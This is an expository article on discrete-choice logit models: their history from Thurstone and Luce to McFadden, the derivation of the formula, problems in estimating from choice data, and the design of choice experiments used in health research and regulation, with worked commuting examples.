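# Discrete-choice logit models and the inference of preferences from behaviour

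## What a discrete-choice model is and where the logit formula comes from

A discrete-choice model is a statistical model of how a person, firm or other chooser picks one option, such as a car, a college or a way of getting to work, from a finite list. An analyst fits the model to records of past choices to estimate how much each feature of the options affected those choices. Economists have used the most common version, the logit model, since the 1970s to measure what people will give up for shorter journeys, greater safety or better health. Since 2025, researchers have also fitted it to the decisions of AI systems.

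A commuter can go to work by bus or by car. The bus takes 40 minutes and costs $2, while the car takes 20 minutes and costs $5 in fuel and parking. Bus and car are the options, and together they form the menu, the finite set from which the commuter makes one choice (much of the literature says "choice set"). Travel time and cost are attributes, meaning measured features of an option. The analyst sees the menu, the attributes and the choice, but has to infer the weight that the commuter puts on a minute and on a dollar. A single choice provides little information about these weights. If she drives, then saving 20 minutes was worth at least $3 to her, but only if the two trips were alike in every other way, and real trips never are. The choices of many commuters with different journeys narrow the weights down much further.

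In the older economics of demand, a shopper can buy slightly more or less of a good, and economists use calculus to find the best amount. The choice between taking the bus and driving to work is discrete, because a commuter picks one or the other. When the bus fare rises by a few cents, most passengers stay on the bus, and a few who were nearly indifferent switch to driving.

### From exact consistency to probabilities

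The idea of inferring preferences from behaviour is older than the logit model. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory only on observable purchases, with no claims about the consumer's satisfaction. This approach is called revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, the purchase reveals that she prefers A to B, and she should then never buy B when she can also afford A. Later economists showed that if her purchases pass a stronger version of this test, which also covers chains of comparisons, then some utility function fits them. The function assigns each basket a number such that she always buys the affordable basket with the highest number. Utility in this sense summarises how she ranks the baskets and need not measure pleasure.

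The consistency has to be exact, so a commuter who takes the bus on Monday and the car on Tuesday, at the same fares and travel times, breaks the rule unless she is indifferent between the two. Yet people do this routinely, and experimenters who offer the same person the same menu twice often get different answers. *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of the period, describes several attempts by economists in the 1950s to deal with consumers who maximise utility imperfectly. Those attempts led them to model the consumer probabilistically, partly under the influence of psychologists' experiments on the rationality of choice.

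Psychology had had such a model since 1927, when L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. In Thurstone's model, a person compares two specimens and judges which is better. Each specimen makes a somewhat different impression on different occasions. Its most frequent impression fixes its place on a psychological scale, and its impressions spread out around that place. The person chooses the specimen that makes the stronger impression at that moment, and so sometimes chooses the one with the lower scale value. This happens often when the two specimens are close together on the scale and rarely when they are far apart.

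Thurstone could therefore calculate the distance between two specimens from the proportion of judgments in favour of each. In the simplest version, his "Case V", the impressions vary independently, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and all have the same spread. The distance is then proportional to the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed proportion. In units of the spread of the difference between two impressions, the distance is zero for a 50–50 split, 1 when 84% of judgments favour the first specimen, and 2 when about 98% do. Thurstone thus measured the scale from the inconsistency of the judgments, which was the decisive change from exact consistency.

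In 1959 another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, reached a similar model by restricting the choice probabilities directly, without assuming anything about impressions. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden 1976), a survey by the economist who completed the logit model after Luce, describes the restriction roughly as requiring that the relative odds between two options stay the same when further options become available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, and psychologists call it Luce's choice axiom.

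A formula follows from the axiom in two steps. Choose any option as a yardstick and write v for the odds of each option against it. The axiom makes these odds the same on every menu, and the probabilities on a menu must add up to one, so

P(i) = v(i) / (sum of v over all options on the menu).

Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea with odds of 2 to 1, and milk over tea with odds of 1 to 1. Under Luce's axiom, she takes coffee half the time from a menu of all three drinks, and tea and milk a quarter of the time each. If milk is removed, the shares of coffee and tea become two thirds and one third, so the odds between them are still 2 to 1. Testing the axiom in its original form requires data from every possible menu, which is seldom feasible. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* gives a version that applies to whatever menus the experimenter has.

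Thurstone had postulated an unobservable process in the mind and Luce a rule about observable frequencies, so it came as a surprise that their predictions were so close. The mathematical psychologist John Yellott recounts this history in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977). Luce's own book included a table in which the two models gave virtually identical predictions for choices between pairs. The predictions are close because the difference between two impressions has a normal distribution in Thurstone's Case V, while Luce's rule requires a logistic distribution, which is also a symmetrical bell but has slightly heavier tails. Luce then asked which distribution of the impressions themselves would give logistic differences, and whether any would reproduce his rule on menus of three or more. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found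 one that does both. Thurstone had never been firmly committed to the normal curve. Yellott quotes his remark that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried".

Jacob Marschak brought these results into economics in 1960, in a paper of his own and another with H. D. Block. He reinterpreted the scale value of a stimulus as the average utility of an option, and the fluctuating impression as a random utility. Block and Marschak proved that every set of choice probabilities that obeys Luce's rule can be generated by some random utility model, but their proof did not give the distribution of the random utilities.

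They also asked the converse question of which choice probabilities maximising choosers could produce. With three options there are six possible rankings, and the probability of choosing 1 over 2 is the combined share of the rankings that place 1 above 2. No ranking can place 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, so the probabilities of those three choices cannot add up to more than 2. If an experimenter observed 80% in each of the three comparisons, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of maximising choosers could have produced the data. Random utility therefore allows more patterns of choice than Samuelson's theory does, but some data would still refute it.

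Daniel McFadden took the last step in his 1974 chapter "Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior". Marschak had given each option a utility without relating it to measured attributes. McFadden wrote each option's average utility as a weighted sum of its attributes, so that an analyst could estimate the weights from ordinary records of choices and then predict choices among options with new attributes. He also proved which distribution of the random part of utility leads to Luce's rule.

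McFadden's motive was practical. He recalled in an essay for Access Magazine that transport planners around 1970 relied on "gravity models", in which the number of trips between two zones of a city rises with the size of the zones and falls with the travel time between them. These models were of little use to a city that wanted to predict the effects of rerouting a bus line. In 1971 he proposed modelling individual travellers instead, with data as detailed as the number of blocks to the nearest stop. Modelling individuals was a departure for economics in general. In *Economic Choices*, his Nobel lecture in economics, McFadden (2000) observed that economists before the 1960s had usually applied their theory to market totals, as if one representative agent had made all the decisions.

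### Deriving the formula

The model starts from one equation for each option:

U = V + e

Here U is the option's utility, and the chooser takes the option with the highest U. V is the systematic utility, the part the analyst explains with attributes, usually as a weighted sum whose weights are the coefficients. The random term e is everything else that affects the option's utility but that the analyst does not observe.

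Suppose that each minute of travel changes the commuter's systematic utility by −0.08 and each dollar by −0.20 (invented numbers, which an analyst would in practice have to estimate). The bus then has V = −3.2 − 0.4 = −3.6 and the car has V = −1.6 − 1.0 = −2.6, so the car is ahead by 1. The commuter still takes the bus whenever its random term exceeds the car's by more than 1. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random terms, so the analyst has to assume one.

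The logit model uses the distribution that Holman and Marley found. Its modern names are the Gumbel distribution and the type-1 extreme value distribution, but Yellott calls it "double exponential" and McFadden's early papers have "Weibull", a name that statisticians now give to a different curve. The probability that a Gumbel term is at most x is

exp(−exp(−x)).

The curve has a single hump, like the normal curve, but a longer tail on the right. Its mean is about 0.58 and its variance is π²/6, or about 1.64. Because utility has no natural unit, the analyst can fix the variance at this value by convention and measure the coefficients relative to it.

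With two options, write d for V1 − V2. The chooser takes option 1 when e2 is smaller than e1 + d. Hold e1 fixed for a moment at some value t. The chance that e2 falls below t + d is exp(−exp(−(t + d))), directly from the definition. Now average this chance over all the values that e1 might take, weighting each by the Gumbel density, which is exp(−t) times exp(−exp(−t)):

P1 = ∫ exp(−exp(−(t + d))) · exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)) dt

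The integral looks forbidding, but one substitution clears it. Put s = exp(−t). The two double exponentials merge, the factor exp(−t) disappears into ds, and what remains is a plain exponential in s, running from zero to infinity:

P1 = ∫ exp(−s · (1 + exp(−d))) ds = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Written out in full,

P1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V1 − V2))).

This is the logistic function of d, so the calculation also proves that the difference between two independent Gumbel terms is logistic. For the commuter d is 1, and the probability of driving is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. At d = 0 it is 50%, at d = 2 it is 88%, and at d = 3 it is 95%. The curve flattens towards both ends, so an extra minute on the bus changes the predicted probability most when d is close to 0. The natural logarithm of the odds P1/P2, known as the log-odds, equals V1 − V2 exactly, so it is a straight line when plotted against d.

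The proof for longer menus runs the same way. Option i wins if the random term of every rival j stays below e(i) + V(i) − V(j). With e(i) fixed, these events are independent, so their chances multiply. The same substitution turns the product into exp(−s · S), where S is the sum of exp(V(j) − V(i)) over all the options, including i itself. The integral over s is 1/S, and multiplying top and bottom by exp(V(i)) gives the general logit formula:

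P(i) = exp(V(i)) / (sum of exp(V(j)) over all options j on the menu)

This is Luce's rule with v equal to exp(V). The same formula, called softmax, converts a language model's scores for possible next words into probabilities.

Suppose the city now opens a train line, and the train takes 30 minutes and costs $3.50. With the invented coefficients, the train's systematic utility is −3.1. Adding 3.6 to all three utilities makes the arithmetic easier and doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula depends only on the differences between utilities.

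| Option | Minutes | Cost | V | V + 3.6 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | $5.00 | −2.6 | 1.0 | 2.718 | 51% |
| Train | 30 | $3.50 | −3.1 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 31% |
| Bus | 40 | $2.00 | −3.6 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 19% |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. The train has taken passengers from the car and the bus in proportion to their earlier shares, so the odds of car against bus are still 2.718 to 1.

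Logit models use the Gumbel distribution instead of the more familiar normal in large part because it is convenient. Normal random terms give a probit model, whose probabilities have no simple closed form when there are three or more options. McFadden reckoned in 1976 that the computation made probit impractical for standard estimation methods when there were more than four options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, wanted to replace the logit model but still described it as the most widely used method for choices among several options, "extremely attractive because of its computational simplicity".

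Yellott gives a more principled argument for the Gumbel distribution. In Yellott's example, a person chooses one drink from a menu of one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and then one drink from a menu with ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that she should be equally likely to choose coffee from either menu. The Gumbel distribution guarantees this, because the largest of ten independent Gumbel terms also has a Gumbel distribution, with the same shape but shifted to the right by the logarithm of ten. Every kind of drink gets the same shift, so the probability of choosing each kind stays the same. Yellott proved that among Thurstone's models with independent and identically distributed terms, only the one with Gumbel terms has this property for any number of copies.

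The size of the menus limits how far choices can confirm the distribution of the random terms. McFadden proved that independent and identically distributed random terms lead to Luce's rule only if they are Gumbel. This result does not extend to data on pairs alone, because Yellott found other distributions, which he called "not at all appealing", whose differences are also logistic. Testing menus of three as well as pairs rules them out. An analyst who has watched commuters choose only between bus and car therefore cannot establish from those choices that the random terms are Gumbel, however well the curve fits.

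### Two readings of the random term

The formula gives the commuter a 73% chance of driving, and there are two quite different ways to understand that number.

On one reading, nothing about the commuter is random. She has fixed tastes and always takes the option she considers best, but the analyst does not know everything that affects her choice. She may have a bad knee and an uphill walk to the stop, or she may like to read on the way. Among all the commuters who face the same times and fares, 73% drive and 27% take the bus, and each would make the same choice again. McFadden arrived at the model this way. In the Access Magazine essay, he describes a population with differing tastes, in which the attributes of the options set the tipping point between people who choose the bus and people who choose the car.

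In the other reading, Thurstone's, the variation is within the commuter. Her utilities shift from one morning to the next, so she herself drives on about 73 mornings in a hundred. She still chooses the option with the highest utility at that moment.

McFadden calls the two accounts "formally equivalent" because a single subject who draws a new utility function for every choice produces the same probabilities as an experimenter who draws a new subject for every choice, each with a fixed utility function. He adds that Thurstone's construction appeals to economists because the version with many fixed subjects agrees with the classical postulates of rationality. The equivalence let economists keep assuming that consumers maximise utility and still fit a model to inconsistent data. It also means that the formula, or its fit to one choice per person, can't be used to tell which account is true.

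The lecture slides *Random Utility Models* give an example in which a person ranks three options on three occasions. Her order is A1, A2, A3 the first time; A2, A3, A1 the second time; and A3, A1, A2 the third time. Her choices are consistent on each occasion, but across the three occasions A1 beats A2 two times out of three, A2 beats A3 two times out of three, and A3 beats A1 two times out of three, a cycle that no single ranking could produce. The three proportions add up to 2, the most that Block and Marschak's condition allows. Three people who each had a different one of these rankings and never changed it would produce the same proportions.

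Repeated choices by the same person can help. If the commuter's unobserved reasons are permanent, she will make the same choice on two mornings with the same times and fares. If her utilities vary independently from day to day, the chance that her two choices match is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 61%. But a switch is not conclusive, because the analyst may have missed a change in circumstances, such as rain or an errand after work.

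The distinction affects what an analyst may conclude about a commuter who takes the bus although the car has the higher systematic utility. If the random term stands for her bad knee, the bus was the better choice for her and the analyst lacked a variable for the knee. If it stands for a momentary lapse of attention, she may have preferred the car. The estimated coefficients could be the same in either case, which is one reason a good fit does not by itself establish what someone prefers.

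### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation needs several assumptions about the chooser and the data, and any of them can fail for real commuters.

- The analyst knows the menu. *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Application to Short-Term Travel Decisions* separates the universal set, which holds every possible option, from the smaller set that is available to a particular person or that she considers, and notes that awareness matters as well as availability. If the analyst lists the car for someone without a licence, her bus trips will look like a dislike of driving.
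- The random terms are independent of one another and identically distributed. Two bus lines with the same unrecorded crowding violate this. Luce's constant odds depend on it, a property that Wise and Hausman call "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".
- All choosers share the same coefficients. In the basic model a surgeon and a student put the same weights on a minute and a dollar, and any difference between them has to go into the random term.
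- Systematic utility is stable. The weights do not drift between the first choice and the last, or between the period of the data and the period that the analyst wants to predict.
- The chooser maximises, taking the option with the highest utility at the time. A commuter who drives out of habit, or because she has misread the bus timetable, leaves the same record as one who weighed the two trips and preferred the car.

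## Collecting choices that can reveal a trade-off

To estimate the commuter's coefficients, an analyst needs to know which trip she chose, which others she could have made, and how much time and money each would have taken, because the logit formula compares all the options available to her. Ordinary records often lack information about the alternatives. A bus company's ticket data, for example, show what its passengers paid, but not whether they own cars or what driving would have cost them.

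The attributes also have to vary separately. Suppose that in every record the car is faster than the bus and costs 15 cents more for each minute it saves, so a drive that saves 20 minutes costs an extra $3. Very different pairs of weights on time and cost then fit the data equally well.

| Weight of a minute saved | Weight of a dollar | Chance of driving to save 20 minutes for $3 | Chance of driving to save 20 minutes for $1 |
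|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 73% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 73% | 95% |

A commuter with the weights in the top row doesn't care about money. With the middle pair she would give up 40 cents to save a minute, and with the bottom pair 20 cents. If the car saves t minutes at 15 cents each, its lead in systematic utility is t × (the weight of a minute − 0.15 × the weight of a dollar). The part in parentheses equals 0.05 in all three rows, so the three pairs predict the same share of drivers. A million more records with the same 15-cent pattern would not help the analyst choose between them. Adding some commuters who can save 20 minutes for $1 would help, because the three pairs predict different shares of drivers among those commuters.

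In real data, time and cost rarely move in perfect proportion. When they come close, the analyst gets estimates, but imprecise ones.

### Observed choices and choice experiments

Revealed-preference data record choices that had real consequences, such as journeys or car purchases. In a choice experiment, the analyst writes menus of options and asks people to choose from each menu, usually in a survey. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, list four possible defects of revealed-preference data. The data contain nothing about services that don't exist yet, it may be unclear which options people had, analysts measure some attributes with error, and some attributes either hardly vary or change together. An experimenter can avoid these defects by offering, for example, a fast and cheap train that no railway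 runs. But respondents don't have to buy a ticket, and they may not choose as they would in real life.

Both problems affected *Joint mixed logit models of stated and revealed preferences for alternative-fuel vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 2000), a study of cars in California. In 1993, 4,747 households completed a questionnaire about hypothetical vehicles. Each menu listed six vehicles, with three of four fuels (petrol, electricity, natural gas and methanol) each offered in two body types. About 15 months later, interviewers returned to 2,857 households and found that 874 had bought a vehicle. The researchers sorted the whole market into 689 categories as the menu for these purchases, and could match only 607 of the purchases to attribute data.

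The purchases revealed little about electric cars, which were not yet widely on sale. The hypothetical choices covered them but produced implausible forecasts when used alone. A respondent might pick the electric car to show support for clean air but not pay extra for one. Brownstone and colleagues concluded that they needed the purchases to realistically estimate body-type choice and the scale (the size of the coefficients relative to the random term).

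Analysts can pool the two sources by assuming that people make the same trade-offs in both but with different amounts of randomness. Morikawa and colleagues did this for a Japanese railway that wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by running more trains with high-grade carriages. They recorded whether people had travelled between two districts by train, bus or car, and asked the same people to rank the three under scenarios such as faster trains or more high-grade ones. If V is the systematic utility of an option, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(V) for an actual journey and to exp(μV) in the survey. A μ below 1 would mean that the survey answers were noisier than the journeys. The researchers required time and cost to have the same coefficients in both sources, then chose the μ and coefficients that made all the observed choices jointly most probable.

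Their estimate of μ was 1.33, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. For business trips, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was about 1,500 yen from actual journeys, 400 yen from survey answers and 560 yen from the pooled data. All three figures are very uncertain, because none of the underlying time coefficients differed from zero at the 5% level. Pooling still let the researchers add high-grade trains to a model of real journeys. They predicted that running 13 such trains a day instead of four would add about 289,000 rail trips a year to a base of 5.4 million. The model's almost exact match to current ridership is weak support for this forecast, because the researchers had fitted a constant for each mode of travel, which guarantees the match.

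### When price follows unseen quality

Revealed-preference data have a further problem wherever sellers set the prices. Suppose the cable company in one town charges $30 a month for dull channels, while the company in another town charges $40 for good ones and attracts more households. An analyst who has the prices but no measure of channel quality will find that the more expensive cable is more popular, and may estimate that households like paying more. Economists call this endogeneity. The price is correlated with the random term, which includes the unmeasured quality, so the price coefficient picks up part of the effect of quality.

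The best-known remedy comes from *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, by Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995). They studied essentially all the car models sold in the United States over twenty years, with sales figures for each model but no records of who bought which car. They gave each model an extra attribute, ξ, for everything that buyers notice and the analyst doesn't record.

The method is easiest to see in a plain logit model. Let buying no car have a systematic utility of zero. The log-odds between a given model and no purchase are then equal to that model's systematic utility:

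ln(share buying the model) − ln(share buying no car) = b·x − a·p + ξ

Here x stands for recorded attributes such as size, p is the price, and a and b are the weights. The left side is calculated from the sales figures, and the right side is linear, with ξ as the error term. Economists deal with a correlation between p and ξ in such an equation by using an instrument, a variable that moves the price but is unrelated to the unseen quality. Berry and colleagues used the attributes of competing cars, because a car with many close rivals has to sell at a smaller markup. Their full model lets tastes differ between buyers, so they had to solve for the left side numerically.

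The instruments depend on recorded attributes being unrelated to unrecorded ones, which Berry and colleagues call a strong assumption. It fails if, for example, the makers of large cars also style them better.

The method also needs accurate market shares, which an analyst can't get from only a few purchases of each product. Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, offer an alternative that works with records of individual choices. The analyst first regresses price on the recorded attributes and the instruments. The residual, the part of the price that these don't explain, carries information about unseen quality. The analyst then adds it to systematic utility as another variable, so the price coefficient reflects only the rest of the variation in price.

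Petrin and Train tried both methods on 11,810 households in 172 local television markets. Each household had an aerial, basic cable, premium cable or a satellite dish. Estimated demand rose with price when they made no correction, but fell with price under either method. The two methods gave very similar estimates, but an instrument related to programme quality could bias both, so the similarity doesn't show that the instruments were good. Petrin and Train add that a monopolist considers demand when setting the price, so unseen quality affects the price in a more complicated way and a simple residual may not remove all of the bias.

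In a choice experiment, the analyst, not the seller, sets the prices. Brownstone and colleagues also told their respondents to treat all unlisted attributes, such as safety and maintenance costs, as the same for every vehicle, but a respondent may still suspect that the most expensive car is the safest.

### When the analyst cannot see the menu

Of the 445 travellers who gave Morikawa and colleagues usable answers, 190 said they had no other way to make the trip. The researchers excluded these travellers when estimating the coefficients, because someone with only one option makes no trade-off. Treating the 133 rail passengers among them as free to choose would have overstated the appeal of trains.

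Asking about availability is fairly easy, but a person may also overlook an option that is available. Researchers call the options that she actually weighs her consideration set. In 1977 the economist Charles Manski included unobserved menus in the random utility model. The probability that someone chooses option i becomes an average over the menus C that she might be considering:

P(i) = sum over all menus C of Q(C) · P(i | C)

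Q(C) is the probability that she considers exactly the options in C, and P(i | C) is the probability that she then picks i.

In the example with the new train line, 51% of commuters who consider all three options drive, 31% take the train and 19% take the bus. Suppose that half of the commuters have never heard of the train, and that 73% of this half drive and 27% take the bus. Overall, 62% of commuters drive, 23% take the bus and only 15% take the train. An analyst who assumes that everyone considered the train will conclude that the bus is more attractive than the train, although commuters who know both prefer the train. The analyst's estimate of the train's systematic utility will be too low by about 0.9, which is equivalent to adding $4.50 to the fare at the invented weight of 0.20 per dollar.

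The analyst sees only P(i), and many combinations of Q and preferences can produce it. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) notes that later researchers have typically separated the two by restricting preferences, consideration or the variation in the data. One such method, by Abaluck and Adams-Prassl in 2021, uses a symmetry that holds in a logit model when everyone considers every option. Raising the bus fare by ten cents then moves as many people to the car as raising the cost of driving by ten cents moves to the bus. In the example with full awareness, both shifts are about 0.19 percentage points. The shifts differ if drivers look up the alternatives only when driving gets more expensive. But they can also differ because a price rise leaves people with less income to spend, so asymmetry alone doesn't prove inattention.

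Other researchers use additional data to estimate which options each person considered. In 2008, Michelle Goeree simulated each consumer's consideration set from the advertising that would have made the consumer aware of a product, according to *Demand Analysis under Price Rigidity and Endogenous Assortment* (2025). Travel cards and shop scanners now record many choices by the same person, and some analysts treat everything a person has chosen before as that person's consideration set. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proves that this method gives the right coefficients in large samples if the choices follow a logit model and the choice probabilities stay the same from one occasion to the next. A change in fares between occasions would violate the second condition.

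Good predictions do not establish how much of a choice is due to preference. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) presents a model that uses only a distribution over consideration sets and a much simplified rule for the final choice. The paper reports that consideration sets alone can account for the strong predictive performance of models with both a consideration stage and a choice stage.

### Designing an experiment in medicine

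Health researchers often use choice experiments, because patients seldom face prices and choose freely, as they would need to for their ordinary behaviour to be informative. *Using a discrete choice experiment to inform the design of programs* describes a typical experiment, on colon cancer screening in North Carolina. Participants saw 16 menus, each with two screening programmes and a third answer, "Given these options, I would not get screened."

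The International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research (ISPOR) published *Conjoint analysis applications in health* (2011) because the field had no agreed standards. "Conjoint analysis" is an umbrella term that includes choice experiments. The report contains a checklist of ten items, which run from the research question, through the attributes, menus and survey, to the statistical analysis and the presentation of results. *Identifying patient preferences for diabetes care*, a plan for an experiment in Samoa, lists the items.

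**Attributes and levels.** Researchers usually start choosing attributes by reviewing published studies and interviewing patients. The FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a draft guideline for drug companies, recommends leaving out attributes that patients find irrelevant, but warns that omitting relevant ones may make the results less useful. An attribute's levels, the values it takes in the experiment, should cover at least the range expected in clinical trials. If an experiment includes side-effect risks only up to 5% and the trial then finds a risk of 12%, the analyst has no data on how patients would weigh the higher risk.

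**Composing the menus.** Four attributes with three levels each make 81 possible treatments and 3,240 possible pairs, far too many to ask about. The analyst can calculate in advance how precise the estimates from a smaller set would be. In a logit model with two options per menu, the calculation uses the information matrix

I = sum over menus of P1 · P2 · d · dᵀ

where P1 and P2 are the choice probabilities and d is the list of differences between the two options' attributes. The inverse of I gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients. A D-optimal design is the set of menus for which the determinant of I is largest.

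With two menus and two attributes, the determinant has a simple form. Let w be P1 · P2 for each menu, t the minutes saved by the faster trip and c its extra cost in dollars:

det I = w1 · w2 · (t1 · c2 − t2 · c1)²

Suppose that one menu offers a saving of 20 minutes for $3 and the analyst has to choose a second. The commuter's invented weights give these results:

| Second menu: what the faster trip offers | Chance of choosing it | Determinant |
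|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes saved for $1.50 more | 62% | 0 |
| 20 minutes saved for $1 more | 80% | 50 |
| 10 minutes saved for $5 more | 45% | 238 |
| 20 minutes saved and $3 saved | 90% | 254 |

The determinant is zero for a 10-minute saving at $1.50, because both menus then have the same price per minute and the analyst can't separate time from cost. A 10-minute saving at $5 is much more informative, because the price per minute is very different and the choice is close to even, which makes w large.

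Most designers would remove the menu with the highest score. Its slower trip is dominated, meaning worse on every attribute that differs, so a commuter can reject it without deciding how much a minute is worth. The logit formula still predicts that 10% of choices will go to the slower trip, and the score treats those choices as informative. Real respondents will probably pick it less often, and those who do may have misread the question. A computer search for the best design therefore needs an explicit rule to exclude dominated pairs.

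The calculation also requires the choice probabilities before anyone has chosen. Designers therefore guess the coefficients, often from a pilot survey, and call a design D-efficient when it scores well on those guesses. The older orthogonal designs keep the attributes uncorrelated and need no such guesses. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* reports that Kinter and colleagues randomly assigned patients with schizophrenia to one of the two types of design and found no difference in the estimated coefficients in an overall test. They considered it more urgent to find out how designs affect respondents. ISPOR's guidance, *Constructing Experimental Designs for Discrete-Choice Experiments* by Johnson, Lancsar and colleagues, compares several approaches without endorsing any.

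Even an efficient design may have too many menus for one person. *Preferences for Postacute Care at Home vs Facilities* describes a design whose 48 menus were divided into six blocks, with each participant given only one block. *Exploring Relative Preferences for HIV Service Features Using Discrete Choice Experiments*, a review, reports that most experiments ask each person between 8 and 16 questions. It criticises one study that asked 20, on the grounds that so many questions tire respondents.

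Health researchers disagree about whether to include an opt-out, which lets respondents refuse every option. The HIV review discourages opt-outs because they can affect the estimates, and *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system* found them in only two of about 30 studies. A patient who opts out doesn't reveal which treatment she prefers. But without an opt-out, a patient who would refuse both treatments has to pick one, and the analyst can't tell how many people would accept either. *Stated Choice Experiments Book Chapter* (2021) describes a compromise in which patients may first refuse both, but those who do must then say which treatment they would take if they had to have one.

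Some respondents favour the option on the left or at the top, which is called position bias. To counter this, Brownstone and colleagues randomised the order of the fuels on their questionnaire. Many researchers also include one dominated menu, as in the North Carolina study, to find people who aren't paying attention. Someone who clicks at random between two treatments still passes this test half the time.

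Another check is to show the same menu twice. An attentive respondent can still fail by choosing differently the second time, because her random terms may change between showings. The FDA's draft warns that most checks cannot by themselves identify answers that researchers should delete. If they delete any, the draft asks them to report the results with and without those answers.

### How regulators use the results

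When a regulator decides whether to approve a treatment, trials can measure how often it works and how often it harms, but not how much benefit would make up for the harm. Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, used epilepsy patients' choices to estimate the weights patients place on benefits and harms. They multiplied these weights by the outcomes in clinical trials to get an expected utility for each drug, and compared the resulting ranking of the drugs with the ranking from the trials alone.

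The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used this kind of evidence mainly for medical devices. In *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, Gebben recalls that the agency considered a preference study published in 2015 when it assessed and approved an obesity device, the first in almost a decade. Later studies helped to widen a product's label and to decide how effective a new treatment would have to be. In *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) designed their experiment on artificial legs to inform such decisions. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) announced final guidance that extends the use of preference studies from the approval decision to the whole life of a device, from the first idea to monitoring after sale. Companies submit the studies voluntarily.

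*Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* reports that European regulators said they rarely received such studies and didn't consider them systematically. The regulators thought the studies could help identify groups of patients who would accept more risk than the majority in return for a benefit, which an average coefficient would hide.

The FDA's draft guideline for drugs, dated November 2025, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and industry agree on common rules. It proposes that companies use preference studies to choose what a trial should measure, to weight the parts of a combined outcome, and to find the highest risk that patients would accept for a given benefit. The studies supplement the evidence on safety and efficacy. The draft leaves out the preferences of carers, and Eglovitch (2026) reported in June, in *European groups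 weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies*, that a major European industry group had asked for them to be included. European groups also questioned how a company could adapt a study from one region for use in another, where patients may have different health care and weigh the same risks differently.

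## Writing down utility and knowing what choices can identify

Before estimating any weights, the analyst has to write systematic utility as a formula. The commuter's formula so far has had two terms:

V = −0.08 × minutes − 0.20 × dollars

This utility function omits comfort, uses the same weights for rich and poor commuters, and treats the fortieth minute on a bus as no worse than the tenth. The analyst can address each of these limitations by adding or changing terms.

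### Adding terms to the formula

Suppose that a car trip and a bus trip take the same time and cost the same, but 60% of commuters drive. The two-term formula predicts an even split. To match the observed split, the analyst adds ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 to the car's utility. This option-specific constant stands for the average effect of everything about the car that the formula omits, such as privacy or room for luggage. It doesn't explain why people like cars, and an analyst who forecasts demand for a new train line has no past choices from which to estimate the train's constant. In an experiment that labels its options only "A" and "B", nobody has a reason to prefer the label A, so a constant for A that is clearly different from zero is a sign of position bias.

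The weights can also depend on who is choosing. In lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, they vary with income and age, and one example divides the cost of an option by the chooser's income. If a dollar has a weight of 0.20 for someone who earns $60,000, its weight is 0.40 at an income of $30,000 and 0.10 at $120,000. If a minute has a weight of 0.08 for everyone, people with incomes of $30,000, $60,000 and $120,000 would pay 20, 40 and 80 cents to save one. The analyst assumed this proportional rise by dividing cost by income. Estimating a separate cost coefficient for each income band could test the assumption.

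For the fortieth minute, the analyst can replace −0.08 × minutes with

−0.04 × minutes − 0.001 × minutes²

An extra minute now lowers utility by about 0.08 on a 20-minute trip and 0.12 on a 40-minute trip. The formula is still a weighted sum, because the analyst treats squared minutes as another attribute. The analyst can add products of attributes in the same way. For example, if a minute standing is worse than a minute sitting, the analyst can add minutes multiplied by a variable that equals 1 when the passenger has no seat and 0 otherwise.

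### What a weighted sum assumes

In a weighted sum, a good attribute compensates for a bad one. With the original weights, ten extra minutes on the bus lower its utility by 0.8 and a $4 discount raises it by 0.8, so the two changes together leave the commuter's probabilities unchanged. The exchange rate is 40 cents a minute whether the trip is short or long, cheap or expensive. Adding squares and products of attributes lets the rate vary, but as long as cost enters as a plain weighted term, a large enough discount makes up for any defect.

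Some people don't trade every attribute against price. For example, no discount compensates a wheelchair user for a bus without a ramp. The logit formula can make her probability of taking that bus very small but never zero, so it is better to remove the bus from her choice set.

Such cases can be hard to spot in the data. Suppose a commuter always takes the faster trip and looks at the price only to break ties. In the records, the trips on each menu differ by at least 5 minutes and by at most $3. Weights of 1.0 per minute and 0.1 per dollar then give the faster trip a utility advantage of at least 4.7, so the model predicts that she takes it more than 99% of the time, and it fits almost perfectly. The weights also imply that she would pay $10 to save a minute, although she never weighs money against time. If she is then offered a saving of 5 minutes for $60, the model predicts a 27% chance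 that she accepts, but she is certain to accept.

### Only differences in utility count

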